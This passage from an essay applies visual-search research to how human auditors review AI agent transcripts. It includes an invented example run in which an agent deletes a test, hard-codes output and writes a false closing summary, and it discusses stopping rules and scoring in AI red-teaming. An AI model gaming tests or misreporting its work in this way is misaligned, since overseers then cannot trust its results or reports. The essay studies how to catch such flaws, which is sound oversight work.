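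The evidence that full working memory causes these misses is more mixed. People miss fewer second targets if the first disappears from the screen once found. This may free up memory, but it also removes a distraction. In *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search* (2019), Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues instead gave people more to remember. In their first experiment, 30 students memorized the colors of four squares, then searched for one or two rectangles with a gap on a particular side. If full memory causes second-target misses, the extra load should have increased them. The students found 49.6% of second targets without the memory task and 49.2% with it. Memorizing shapes also had no effect in two more experiments.

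Accuracy on the memory task fell from 85% when students did it alone to 77% when they also searched displays with two targets. They may have kept up their search by putting less effort into remembering the colors, in which case the extra load was lighter than the researchers intended. The result is evidence against a simple version of the memory explanation, but it doesn't bear on the attentional blink.

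A study of differences between people also fits poorly with resource depletion. Adamo tested 58 people on both the rapid stream and a letter search. Those whose attention took longer to recover from the blink missed more second targets. The depth of the blink, which he had chosen to measure limited capacity, did not predict misses. This suggests that misses depend on how long the first find occupies a person rather than how much attention it takes.

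### Targets that people look at and still miss

Eye tracking can narrow down the cause of a miss by showing whether the person looked at the target and for how long. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that Kundel and Nodine developed for classifying missed nodules on chest X-rays. If the radiologist's gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, the miss is a search error. If the gaze stayed there for less than 600 milliseconds, it is a recognition error, meaning the radiologist failed to pick the nodule out from its background. If the gaze stayed longer, it is a decision error, meaning the radiologist noticed something and dismissed it. Kundel and Nodine classed about 30% of misses as search errors, 25% as recognition errors and 45% as decision errors.

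The 600-millisecond limit is crude because some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others. Berbaum's group checked it in 2000 by asking radiologists to describe their search aloud. Classifying the misses by what the radiologists said gave fewer decision errors and more recognition errors than classifying them by the time limit.

These categories apply to any miss. For second targets, the share in each category depends heavily on the task. Adamo reports that search errors made up 8% of second-target misses in Samuel's chest X-ray study but 55% in a letter search.

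One likely reason the results differ is that a T is easy to tell from an L, so people usually recognize it once they look at it, whereas a tumor can resemble normal tissue even when a radiologist looks straight at it. Radiologists also know where abnormalities tend to occur and look there, while the letters appear in random places. Different definitions of "seen" may also contribute, since Adamo's eye-tracking experiment counted a letter as seen only if the gaze fell within 1.3 degrees of it, a much smaller area than Kundel and Nodine allowed around a nodule. Adamo and colleagues caution in their review that nobody has tested why the results differ.

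If a person looked at a second target but didn't recognize it, that is evidence against the explanation that they stopped searching too soon, since their search had reached it. A target they never looked at fits all three explanations: they may have stopped too soon, been drawn only to items that resembled the first find, or taken in less from the edges of their vision because the first find was occupying them.

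No comparable figures exist for transcripts, but reading code seems closer to reading X-rays in this respect. An auditor could read the hard-coded output at step 310 of the billing run and not recognize it as a flaw. A record that the auditor opened step 310 would rule out only a miss caused by never opening it.

### The attentional template theory

In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues proposed a single mechanism to account for the evidence on all three explanations. An attentional template is the mental description of a target that guides a person's search. After practice, people can keep templates in long-term memory, where they take up little capacity. According to the theory, finding a target brings its template back into working memory, with three consequences:

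- The template steers attention toward similar targets, so people miss more dissimilar ones, as in the app studies.
- Maintaining the template uses capacity that people need to recognize any other target, which would explain the attentional blink.
- The template fades, so people who search for longer after a find do more of their searching after its influence has gone.

The last point could also explain the correlations between search time and misses. People who keep searching for longer might find more because their attention has recovered, not only because they cover more of the image.

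When people collect many targets of different types from the same display, they tend to pick several of one type in a row before switching, as they would if each find made them look for more of the same. *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors* (Adamo and Schmidt, 2024) tested the theory in three behavioral experiments and one that recorded brain activity. People searched for up to two Ts or Ls, and missed the second target more often when it differed from the first in shape and rotation. The P300, a brain response linked to recognizing a target, was also smaller when the two targets differed.

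However, the similarity effect appeared only when searches lasted a second or less, which limits what the theory can explain. Hollingworth's participants missed faint faces despite searching for about nine seconds after a find. A template that fades within a second could have affected only the first part of that search. Early termination also has no significant role in the theory, but Hollingworth and colleagues found that it was a substantial cause of misses.

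Both findings may be right for their own tasks. Someone can check 25 well-separated letters in a few seconds and be fairly sure they have seen them all, so brief lapses of attention account for a larger share of the misses. In a dense forest scene it is hard to know when the search is complete, so the decision to stop matters more. A 600-step transcript resembles the forest scene more than the letters, so early termination is probably the most important of the three explanations for audits. This is an inference from the structure of the tasks, since nobody appears to have timed how long auditors keep searching after a find.

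### Predictions for the billing run

What follows are predictions, not findings. Suppose an auditor reads the billing run in order and finds the deleted test at step 40.

If early termination is the cause, the auditor will stop reading or start to skim, and will miss flaws of every kind in the later steps. The auditor should also raise fewer false alarms there. The chance of catching flaws before step 40 would be unaffected, because the auditor had already read that far. The audit software could detect stopping or skimming by recording how long the auditor spends on each step.

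If perceptual set is the cause, the auditor will read on at the same pace but look mainly for deletions. They would notice another deleted test and miss the hard-coded output, wherever each one was. An auditor who thinks of the first flaw as "deleted files" would be less likely to notice step 310 than one who thinks of it as "cheating on the tests".

If resource depletion is the cause, the auditor will miss flaws that come soon after step 40, because they are still working out what the deletion means or how to describe it. They should miss the most in dense passages. The attentional blink lasts about half a second, which is too short to matter much, since a person reading 250 words a minute covers only about two words in that time. But an auditor could puzzle over a deleted test for minutes, and the effect could last as long as they kept the problem in mind.

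The billing run can't separate these explanations because its second flaw is both far from the first and different in kind. An experiment would need versions of the run that vary distance and kind separately. The table shows where each explanation, taken alone, predicts that finding the deleted test would make auditors miss the second flaw more often.

| Second flaw | Early termination | Perceptual set | Resource depletion |
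|---|---|---|---|
| Another deleted test, step 45 | Little change | No increase | More misses |
| Hard-coded output, step 45 | Little change | More misses | More misses |
| Another deleted test, step 310 | More misses | No increase | Little change |
| Hard-coded output, step 310 | More misses | More misses | Little change |

The attentional template theory predicts the most misses in the second row, where the new flaw is close to the first but unlike it. By step 310 the template should have faded, unless the auditor was still thinking about deletions.

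None of these explanations fits the false closing summary very well. An auditor who has found the deleted test already knows the fact that contradicts the summary, so the first find could make the false summary easier to detect.

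## When is it reasonable to stop after one flaw?

An auditor can reasonably stop reading a transcript after one flaw if that flaw answers the audit's question, or if reading another transcript would be a better use of time. The second condition depends partly on whether flaws tend to occur together.

### What one flaw can settle

An auditor who only has to decide whether a run is clean can stop after one flaw, provided it is real and relevant. If Ben, the lenient auditor in the invented example, rejected runs as soon as he suspected a flaw, he would reject more than two clean runs for each flawed one.

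A real flaw may not answer the auditor's question. If the grader restores deleted tests, the deletion at step 40 doesn't invalidate the billing run's score, but the hard-coded output at step 310 still could. An auditor who stopped at step 40 would have rejected the score for the wrong reason.

Stopping after one flaw doesn't affect an estimate of how many runs contain at least one, but it leaves a list of flaws incomplete and distorts estimates of how common particular kinds are. Suppose 20 of 200 runs contain hard-coded output, and in 12 of those 20 the agent deleted a test earlier. Auditors who stop at the first flaw will report hard-coded output in at most 8 runs, or 4%, when the true figure is 10%. Correcting for the auditors' hit rate won't help if the team measured that rate on transcripts with only one flaw, because those transcripts contain no earlier flaw for auditors to stop at.

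### The value of another minute

Ecologists have studied when an animal should leave one feeding place for the next. The best-known answer is Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem of 1976, which Hong and Wolfe (2024) explain in *Research on re-searching* with the example of berry picking. A picker should leave a bush when the rate of picking there drops to the average rate for the whole outing. That average includes the time spent walking between bushes, so pickers should stay longer at each bush when the walks are longer. For an auditor, the equivalent of walking is opening a new transcript and working out what the agent was supposed to do.

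The theorem suits berries better than flaws. An auditor can read for half an hour without finding anything, so the current rate of finding flaws is usually zero, and the rule would tell the auditor to abandon almost every transcript at once. Hong and Wolfe describe a solution, which is to use the rate the searcher expects instead of the rate observed at that moment. For an audit, the rule becomes:

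keep reading while (expected value of the next minute here) > (average value of a minute across the whole queue)

The value of a minute of reading depends on how likely the auditor is to find a flaw in that time and how much the flaw matters. The rule aims to get the most value from limited hours, not to miss as few flaws as possible. If an organization needs a complete account of one run, such as a serious incident, the rest of the queue is irrelevant and the auditor should read to the end.

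### When flaws cluster

Finding a flaw changes what the auditor should expect from the rest of the run. Consider an invented queue in which 90% of runs are fairly sound, with an average of 0.1 flaws each, and 10% are bad, with an average of 2. Within each group, the number of flaws per run follows a Poisson distribution, which applies when events occur independently at a constant average rate. The chance that a run with an average of m flaws has none is e^(−m), and the chance that it has exactly one is m·e^(−m). For a run picked at random:

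P(at least one flaw) = 0.9(1 − e^(−0.1)) + 0.1(1 − e^(−2)) = 0.0856 + 0.0865 = 0.172

P(at least two flaws) = 0.9(1 − 1.1e^(−0.1)) + 0.1(1 − 3e^(−2)) = 0.0042 + 0.0594 = 0.064

P(another flaw, given one) = 0.064 / 0.172 = 0.37

Finding a flaw in a run is a reason to keep reading. About 17% of runs contain a flaw, and 37% of those contain another. Bad runs make up a tenth of all runs but half of those with any flaw.

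An early find is an even stronger reason to keep reading. Suppose the auditor notices every flaw they read, flaws are equally likely at any step, and the first one turns up at step 40 of 600. The chance that this is a bad run is now 66%, and the auditor should expect 1.27 more flaws in the remaining 560 steps. The first 560 steps of a new run would contain 0.27 on average. If all flaws take equally long to find and report, switching to a new run makes sense only if a flaw there is worth nearly five times as much as another flaw in this one.

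Leaving a run early makes the most sense when the run looks clean. After 300 steps without a flaw, the expected number of flaws per step falls to about 60% of that in a new run. Leaving then may be worthwhile if auditors can get into new transcripts quickly, but it creates a gap in coverage.

All of this depends on flaws clustering. The table compares the invented queue with two others that have the same average of 0.29 flaws per run.

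| How flaws are distributed | Expected in the last 560 steps, after one flaw at step 40 | Expected in the last 560 steps, after 40 clean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered in a few bad runs | 1.27 | 0.25 |
| Independent, with every run equally prone | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Never more than one per run | 0 | 0.28 |

If flaws are independent, finding one doesn't change the chance of finding another in the rest of the run. If no run has more than one, reading on after finding it wastes time. Runs could be limited to one flaw if the test software ends a run at the first violation, or if a trainer has planted exactly one flaw in each flawed practice transcript. Even when flaws cluster, moving on to another transcript can be better if the remaining flaws are probably repeats of a known problem, or if the unread transcripts come from a more dangerous system.

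Real flaws probably cluster somewhat. An agent that deletes a test because it can't pass honestly may cheat again later for the same reason. A team can check for clustering by counting the flaws in each of a set of transcripts. If flaws are independent and every run is equally prone to them, the variance of these counts should roughly equal their average. In the clustered queue, the average is 0.29 but the variance is 0.61. This check only works if auditors read each transcript carefully to the end. If they stop after one flaw, they never record two, and clustered flaws look evenly spread.

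### Do people search this way?

Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd (2008), in *Patch leaving in humans*, tested the rule with a computer game in which 100 people earned €0.20 for each fish they caught. Fish surfaced occasionally in a pond, and less often as the player caught more of them. Players could move to a new pond at any time, but the move took 15 or 25 seconds. For some players, every pond held almost the same number of fish. For others, the number varied at random, and for the rest, the fish were concentrated in a few ponds.

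When fish were clustered in some ponds, the best strategy was to stay about 17 seconds longer for each fish caught. When fish were spread randomly across ponds, a catch should have made almost no difference to how long players stayed, and when fish were spread evenly, it should have made them leave much sooner. Players in every group stayed about 19 seconds longer per catch, as if the fish were always clustered. Of the 100 players, 96 spent longer per pond, on average, than the best strategy required, and the groups caught fish at 72% to 86% of the best possible rate.

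This looks like the opposite of early termination. The number of remaining targets may explain the difference. The ponds held almost ten fish on average, so many usually remained after one catch, whereas Hollingworth's forest scenes never contained more than two faces. Still, a fifth of departures came within four seconds of a catch, typically after a long wait for that fish. Hutchinson and colleagues suspected that during a long wait, players promised themselves they would leave after the next fish. An auditor who has read hundreds of clean steps might similarly decide to stop at the first flaw.

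Other experiments suggest that people adjust their searches to how targets are distributed, but not enough. In a 2010 presentation, *Human search strategies are informed by complex target distribution statistics*, Cain, Vul and colleagues reported that people searched longer after finding a target when targets tended to cluster. In *A Bayesian Optimal Foraging Model of Human Visual Search* (2012), Cain, Vul and colleagues gave separate groups displays with different distributions of targets but the same overall prevalence. People searched longer when they expected more targets, and they revised their expectations during each search. But compared with an ideal observer, who makes the best use of the available information, they behaved as if targets were more evenly spread than they were. An auditor who made the same mistake with clustered flaws would stop too soon on transcripts that contain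 many of them.

The fish players had less chance to learn, since half of them visited 14 ponds or fewer in the whole session. This may be why they didn't adapt to the distribution.

Wolfe (2013), in *When is it time to move to the next raspberry bush?*, found that the marginal value theorem described people's behavior well in four experiments where the patches were similar. In two more experiments, where patches varied in quality or were harder to see clearly, people's behavior differed strongly from the theorem's predictions. An audit resembles these last two experiments more closely because transcripts vary a great deal.

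*Patches half-empty* (Hong and Wolfe, 2025), a conference presentation, describes the closest laboratory equivalent to a queue of mostly clean runs. People had ten minutes to collect good targets, and in one condition half the patches contained only bad ones. They picked a few bad targets before leaving these patches, apparently to check that there was nothing better. They also tended to leave good patches early, while they were still finding targets quickly. If auditors do the same, checking that clean runs are clean would take time away from the runs with the most flaws.

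### Expecting another target

The rule depends on what the searcher expects, and people differ in this. In an experiment described in Adamo and colleagues' review, Stothart and Brockmole (2019, *“Satisfaction” in search*) sometimes asked people who had just found a target whether they expected another. Those who more often expected one searched for longer after the first find and missed fewer second targets. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because people who search thoroughly find more second targets and so learn to expect them.

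In a master's thesis, *Expectations Influence Visual Search*, Hartzell (2017) avoided part of this problem by teaching people what to expect. Thirty-six students learned that a circle or square shown before a search predicted the number and colors of the targets. They then looked for one or two Ts among Ls. When their training gave them less reason to expect a second T, they responded sooner and missed it more often. They also looked less at items in unexpected colors, so expectation affected where they searched as well as how long.

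These students may have been acting reasonably. If second targets are rare after a particular first find, stopping soon is efficient even though it occasionally misses one, so a miss doesn't show that stopping was a bad decision. The decision is bad if it rests on a wrong estimate of what remains, and auditors may well have wrong estimates. If they learn from past reports that runs seldom contain more than one flaw, but the auditors who wrote those reports stopped after the first, they will stop early too and add more reports that support the same expectation.

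### Stopping in manual red-teaming

A red-teamer who gets a model to misbehave can stop, try variations on what worked, or try something different. The best choice depends on the purpose of the exercise. One confirmed success is enough to show that someone can get past a safeguard, but if the developer wants to know which weaknesses to fix, most of the work remains.

AI red-teaming has no agreed definition of a finished exercise. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a lack of consensus on its scope, structure and assessment criteria. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some instructions named a single area of risk, while others asked people to find any harmful behavior. Some never defined "harmful". Without a definition of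 harm or a list of areas to cover, a red-teamer has little basis other than the time limit for deciding when to stop.

Payment affects the decision too. Feffer and colleagues found incentives that included fixed fees, prize money and appeals to help make AI safe. Suppose a red-teamer has an hour left and each attempt takes five minutes. Variations on a successful attack work half the time, and new ideas work a tenth of the time. The table shows the expected earnings from spending the hour on each.

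| Payment scheme | Twelve variations | Twelve new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| $20 for every success | $120 | $24 |
| $20 for the first success of each kind | $0 | $24 |

A red-teamer following the same stopping rule should repeat an old attack if the sponsor pays for every success, but abandon it if the sponsor pays only for new kinds of failure. A sponsor who pays for every success and receives fifty versions of one failure therefore has no reason to blame the red-teamers' attention.

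Some public exercises have sought both many flaws and varied ones. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) write in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that red-teaming appears to aim mainly for coverage, meaning a full view of the ways a system can cause harm. They describe a 2024 exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to produce as many violations as possible from three models, for example by getting a meal planner to give harmful advice. A later exercise covered six categories of risk, and the organizers chose its team from the 30 highest scorers in the first. Unless such scores discount repeats, they favor people who find one productive weakness and keep using it.

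A first success could also lead human red-teamers to try a narrower range of approaches without any financial incentive, but no published experiment appears to have measured this. People collecting targets from a display tend to pick several of one type in a row, but Wolfe, Cain and Aizenman (2019), in *Guidance and selection history in hybrid foraging visual search*, found this tendency only when the types differed in basic features such as color and shape, not when they were letters such as p and d. The analogy to red-teaming is weak because ideas for testing a model are even less like colored shapes than letters are.

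More evidence exists on automated red-teaming, where one AI system attacks another. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) compared several configurations:

| Attackers | Reported findings | Real attacks | Types of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One optimized agent | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| Three simple agents, different strategies | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Three simple agents, same starting seed | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The optimized agent ranks first by number of real attacks and last by variety. The numbers are far too small to show which configuration is better, and using different strategies found no more types than using the same seed. But they do show that the choice of score can reverse a ranking, and that counting unconfirmed findings would be misleading.

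Variety matters partly because developers use successful attacks to train defenses. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that a red-teamer's output limits what a defender can learn, and recommends reporting coverage alongside the success rate. It also cites OpenAI's requirement that its red-teamer not settle into a single style of attack. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes methods that reward automated attackers for novelty, or for differing from their own past attempts. Organizers could reward people for the same things.

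*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a fuller scoring system. It counts the distinct, confirmed weaknesses found per unit of time, how many of six threat categories they fall into, and how much they differ from known examples. It also measures severity, false positives and whether each weakness can be reproduced. Most of these measures would work for manual exercises, although someone would have to decide when two successes count as the same weakness.

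Organizers also choose the categories. Feffer and colleagues call risk coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery", because the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. They adapted five sets of instructions written for people and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks in total. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. The study measured how often an AI attacker succeeded, so it doesn't show which instructions would lead people to find a wider variety of flaws.

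AutoPI's coverage score counts a category as covered once one attack in it has succeeded, so an uncovered category may be one the model resists well or one that nobody tried seriously. To tell these apart, people running a manual exercise need to record failed attempts as well as successes, and to set a minimum effort for each category before anyone treats it as finished.

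## Are flaws missed because they are rare?

People's expectations affect how readily they report a target, as well as how long they search. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Much of this strictness is reasonable if misses and false alarms are equally harmful, but in an audit they seldom are.

### One target in a hundred

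Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the best-known demonstration that people miss more targets when targets are rare in 2005. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images with some of the ambiguity of baggage X-rays. Brunyé and colleagues report that the volunteers found about 93% of the tools when half the images contained one, but only about 70% when one image in a hundred did. False alarms fell as misses rose, which suggests that volunteers needed stronger evidence before reporting a tool, rather than that they became worse at distinguishing tools from other objects.

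Later studies support this interpretation. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons between searches where about half the cases had targets and searches where 1% to 30% did. Rarity made people's criterion stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favor striking results. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked usable data.

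Many real targets are rarer than one in a hundred. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 prohibited items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. According to *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. Players also had less practice at recognizing the rarest items, so low expectations may not explain the whole gap. The result suggests that auditors could easily miss a rare kind of flaw even when flaws in general are common.

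### Stricter and quicker

Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed in 2010 that people use two thresholds when they search. One is how much evidence they need before they call an item a target, and the other is how long they will search before deciding a case has no target. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner. When Wolfe and Van Wert made targets very common, people needed less evidence, so they made more false alarms and fewer misses.

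Eye tracking supports both parts of this account. When a target is rare, people are more likely to never look at it, and more likely to dismiss it when they do look.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected instead that people had often seen the target but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among other objects, and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer.

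| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before their corrections, people in the second group had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, much like the first group. Many of the misses were therefore slips that people noticed a moment later.

Slips may not explain the whole effect. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% after corrections. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in the group, that is weak evidence that rarity had no effect. Wolfe's team found that penalizing people for answering too quickly left the miss rate high, although Fleck and Mitroff replied that monitoring their own speed may have distracted the participants. In 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe let people correct their answers in a simulated baggage search, and participants still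 missed a larger share of targets when they were rare.

Slips probably matter little in audits, because an auditor may spend 40 minutes on a transcript. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took less than three seconds per display, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips explained the misses of radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

Boredom may also make people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for Ts among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They missed more Ts when their minds had wandered.

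The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. For displays containing a T, the statistical model that fitted best included no effect of rarity on accuracy or mind wandering, so it can't explain how rarity causes misses through mind wandering. Another part of the analysis found that rarity increased mind wandering and also had a direct effect on misses. People in the 10% group answered the question after only about 36 displays that contained a T, so there may be too little data to settle which model is right. Some people may also have realized they had just missed a T, as Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers often did, and inferred that their minds had wandered. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect too.

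### What an ideal auditor would miss

Some of the extra misses are reasonable. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* compares looking for lions in a local park with looking for them on safari. Most people would search the park briefly and distrust a glimpse of something light brown, but on safari they would search much longer and take the same glimpse seriously.

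Signal detection theory gives the size of a reasonable shift. Let p be the share of transcripts that are flawed, and let x be the strength of the auditor's impression, in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two bell curves. The average is then −d′/2 for clean transcripts and +d′/2 for flawed ones. The ratio of the curves' heights at x shows how much more often a flawed transcript produces that impression than a clean one does:

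likelihood ratio = e^(−(x − d′/2)²/2) / e^(−(x + d′/2)²/2) = e^(d′x)

Multiplying this ratio by p/(1 − p), the odds before reading, gives the odds that the transcript is flawed. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the auditor should report a flaw whenever those odds exceed 1:

e^(d′x) × p/(1 − p) > 1

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the ideal criterion:

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

The miss rate is then Φ(c − d′/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. The false-alarm rate is Φ(−c − d′/2). The table gives both rates for an auditor with a d′ of 2, the same as Ana and Ben.

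| Share of transcripts with a flaw | Ideal c | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.69 | 5% | 38% |
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 1.95 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |

The rates from CAISI, Zhang and METR given earlier run from 1% to about 80%, which covers most of this range. For an auditor, the relevant rate is the share of flawed runs in the queue they read, which will be higher if a filter has already removed runs that look clean.

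If all mistakes are equally bad, an auditor using the ideal criterion can still miss 83% of flaws when flaws are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts are flawed. With the ideal criterion, the auditor misses about 17 flaws and wrongly reports one or two clean transcripts, for a total of about 18 mistakes. With a criterion of zero, the auditor misses only three flaws but wrongly reports about 155 clean transcripts. The ideal criterion is only slightly better than reporting nothing, which results in 20 mistakes.

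The comparison changes if a miss costs more than a false alarm. If it costs R times as much, the ideal criterion becomes:

c = [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln R] / d′

When 2% of transcripts are flawed, (1 − p)/p is 49, so an R of 49 brings c back to zero and the miss rate back to 16%. For example, if a colleague needs 20 minutes to dismiss a false report, the auditor should use a criterion of zero when a missed flaw does as much harm as about 16 hours of wasted work. Many flaws, such as a faked result in a safety test, would do more harm than that.

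An error may have different consequences for the auditor than for the organization. An auditor whose manager counts wrong verdicts, or who is embarrassed by groundless reports, has good reason to be strict about what they flag. Some of their misses are then a sensible response to the wrong incentives, and telling them to concentrate will not help. In the earlier example, where 10% of transcripts were flawed, Ana's criterion of 1.0 is close to ideal if a miss and a false alarm are about equally bad. Ben's criterion of −0.28 would be ideal if a miss were about 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

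### Real searchers and the ideal

Fleck and Mitroff also reported false alarms, so the same formulas give a rough estimate of how close their volunteers came to the ideal. These calculations use the group that could not correct its answers and assume that misses and false alarms are equally bad.

| Share of displays with a tool | False alarms | d′ | Actual c | Ideal c | Actual misses | Ideal misses |
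|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 | 0 | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 | 1.04 | 31% | 20% |

Sensitivity hardly changed. As tools became rarer, people's criterion for reporting a tool rose by 0.78, about three-quarters of the ideal rise of 1.04, so they did not overreact to rarity. They missed more than the ideal observer because they were already too strict when half the displays contained a tool. Even when only 2% of displays contained a tool, they behaved as if a false alarm were about three times as bad as a miss, although their instructions stressed not missing any "dangerous" items.

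These figures are approximate. They combine the results of ten people, who made about 17 false alarms in total. Some misses were slips, and others may have occurred because people stopped before they reached the tool. Both kinds of miss would make their criterion look stricter than it was.

Rewards can offset some of the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger influence. So an organization that tells auditors a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm shouldn't assume they will adjust their criterion all the way to zero.

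Transcripts also differ from these tasks in having hundreds of steps, so a single flaw in the billing run would leave 599 of its 600 steps clean. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people watched for targets without giving a verdict on each trial, and the frequency of targets did not affect false alarms. The paper suggests that people who are unsure about a trial sometimes base their verdict on how often earlier trials contained a target. An auditor who has to rule each transcript clean or flawed could do the same, but one who only marks suspicious steps may have less opportunity to.

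### Radiologists and baggage screeners

The strongest evidence from working professionals comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, and the added cases barely changed how often it appeared in the workload. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half contained cancer, according to the news article *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*. The miss rate was 30% in the clinic, more than double the rate in the session, but false alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic.

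The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. Readers in a special session know that someone is testing them and have no patients waiting for results. The sample was also small, since 30% of 50 cancers is only 15. Wolfe suggests that rarity might cause about half of the errors in breast screening. That estimate assumes that the 50 cancers were about as hard to find as those in ordinary screening, but the researchers had chosen fairly subtle ones.

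Fleck and Mitroff cite a large laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues (2003), which found that the frequency of disease had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. This seems to contradict the result above, but researchers in this field usually measure accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which stays the same if readers only become stricter. If Gur's study used that measure, its finding would agree with the stable detectability in Caruso and colleagues' analysis, and radiologists could still have missed more disease when it was rare. Caruso and colleagues describe the laboratory evidence from radiologists as mixed on whether rarity affects detectability or the threshold.

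Newly trained airport screeners and specialists who read cervical cancer tests also miss more when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% in airport baggage screening. That figure is weak evidence about the effect of rarity without a comparison in which the same screeners search for common targets.

The same paper describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce the effect in the laboratory. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on their accuracy. People then found more of the rare targets but also made more false alarms, as they would if they had become more willing to report a target. This is one argument for planting known flaws in an audit queue.

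### When the category widens

Rarity can also make people less strict about what counts as the thing they are looking for. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people started calling some purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began seeing neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began judging harmless ones unethical. The change occurred even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

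Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback can determine whether people become stricter or more lenient as a target becomes rarer. They showed 51 people a series of dots, half of them blue at first and later only 10%. When people were told after each answer whether it was right, they became stricter about calling a dot blue. The same people became more lenient when they received no feedback.

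Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are nearly always saying "no" and compensate by saying "yes" more often. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms, so they say "yes" less. But the effect of withholding feedback varies with the setting. Caruso and colleagues report that in searches for road hazards and diseased blood cells, it removed the shift toward strictness but did not make people more lenient. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, yet their volunteers still missed more of the tools when they were rare. Those volunteers knew how common tools were from a notice before each set, and a hammer is easier to define than the point where purple becomes blue.

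Both effects could therefore occur in the same audit. A deleted test is clear-cut, like a hammer, so auditors who rarely see one would tend to miss it. "Overselling" has no sharp boundary, so if serious cases became rare, auditors might start to report summaries that were merely optimistic. The recorded rate of overselling would then stay steady even as the agents improved. A team could check for this by having auditors judge a fixed set of old transcripts again without seeing the earlier verdicts.

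Auditors are also likely to get one-sided feedback. Someone usually checks the flaws they report, so they hear about their false alarms, but few people reread the transcripts they passed, so they seldom hear about their misses. If auditors respond to feedback as Lyu's volunteers did, this should make them stricter about what they report as a flaw. This is an inference from experiments with dots and shapes, not from studies of audits.

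### Flaws that nobody listed

Auditors often receive a list of known flaws and a request to report anything else that looks wrong. Similarly, radiologists checking an X-ray for pneumonia should also report signs of cancer or a broken rib, which they call incidental findings.

Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, created a laboratory version of this task. People memorized three specific objects, such as a particular rabbit, and three categories, such as masks or furniture. They then searched displays for any of the six. In one experiment, 12 people did this with different mixes of targets:

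| Mix of targets | Specific objects missed | Category members missed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% specific, 20% category | 5% | 37.5% |
| Half and half | 9% | 23% |
| 20% specific, 80% category | 17% | 14% |

Rarity and vagueness both contributed to the misses. People missed more than twice as many category members as specific objects even when the two were equally common. The gap was widest when category members were also rare, and it disappeared when they were four times as common as specific objects. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that people learn how long to search partly from the easy targets, so they stop searching before finding the harder ones.

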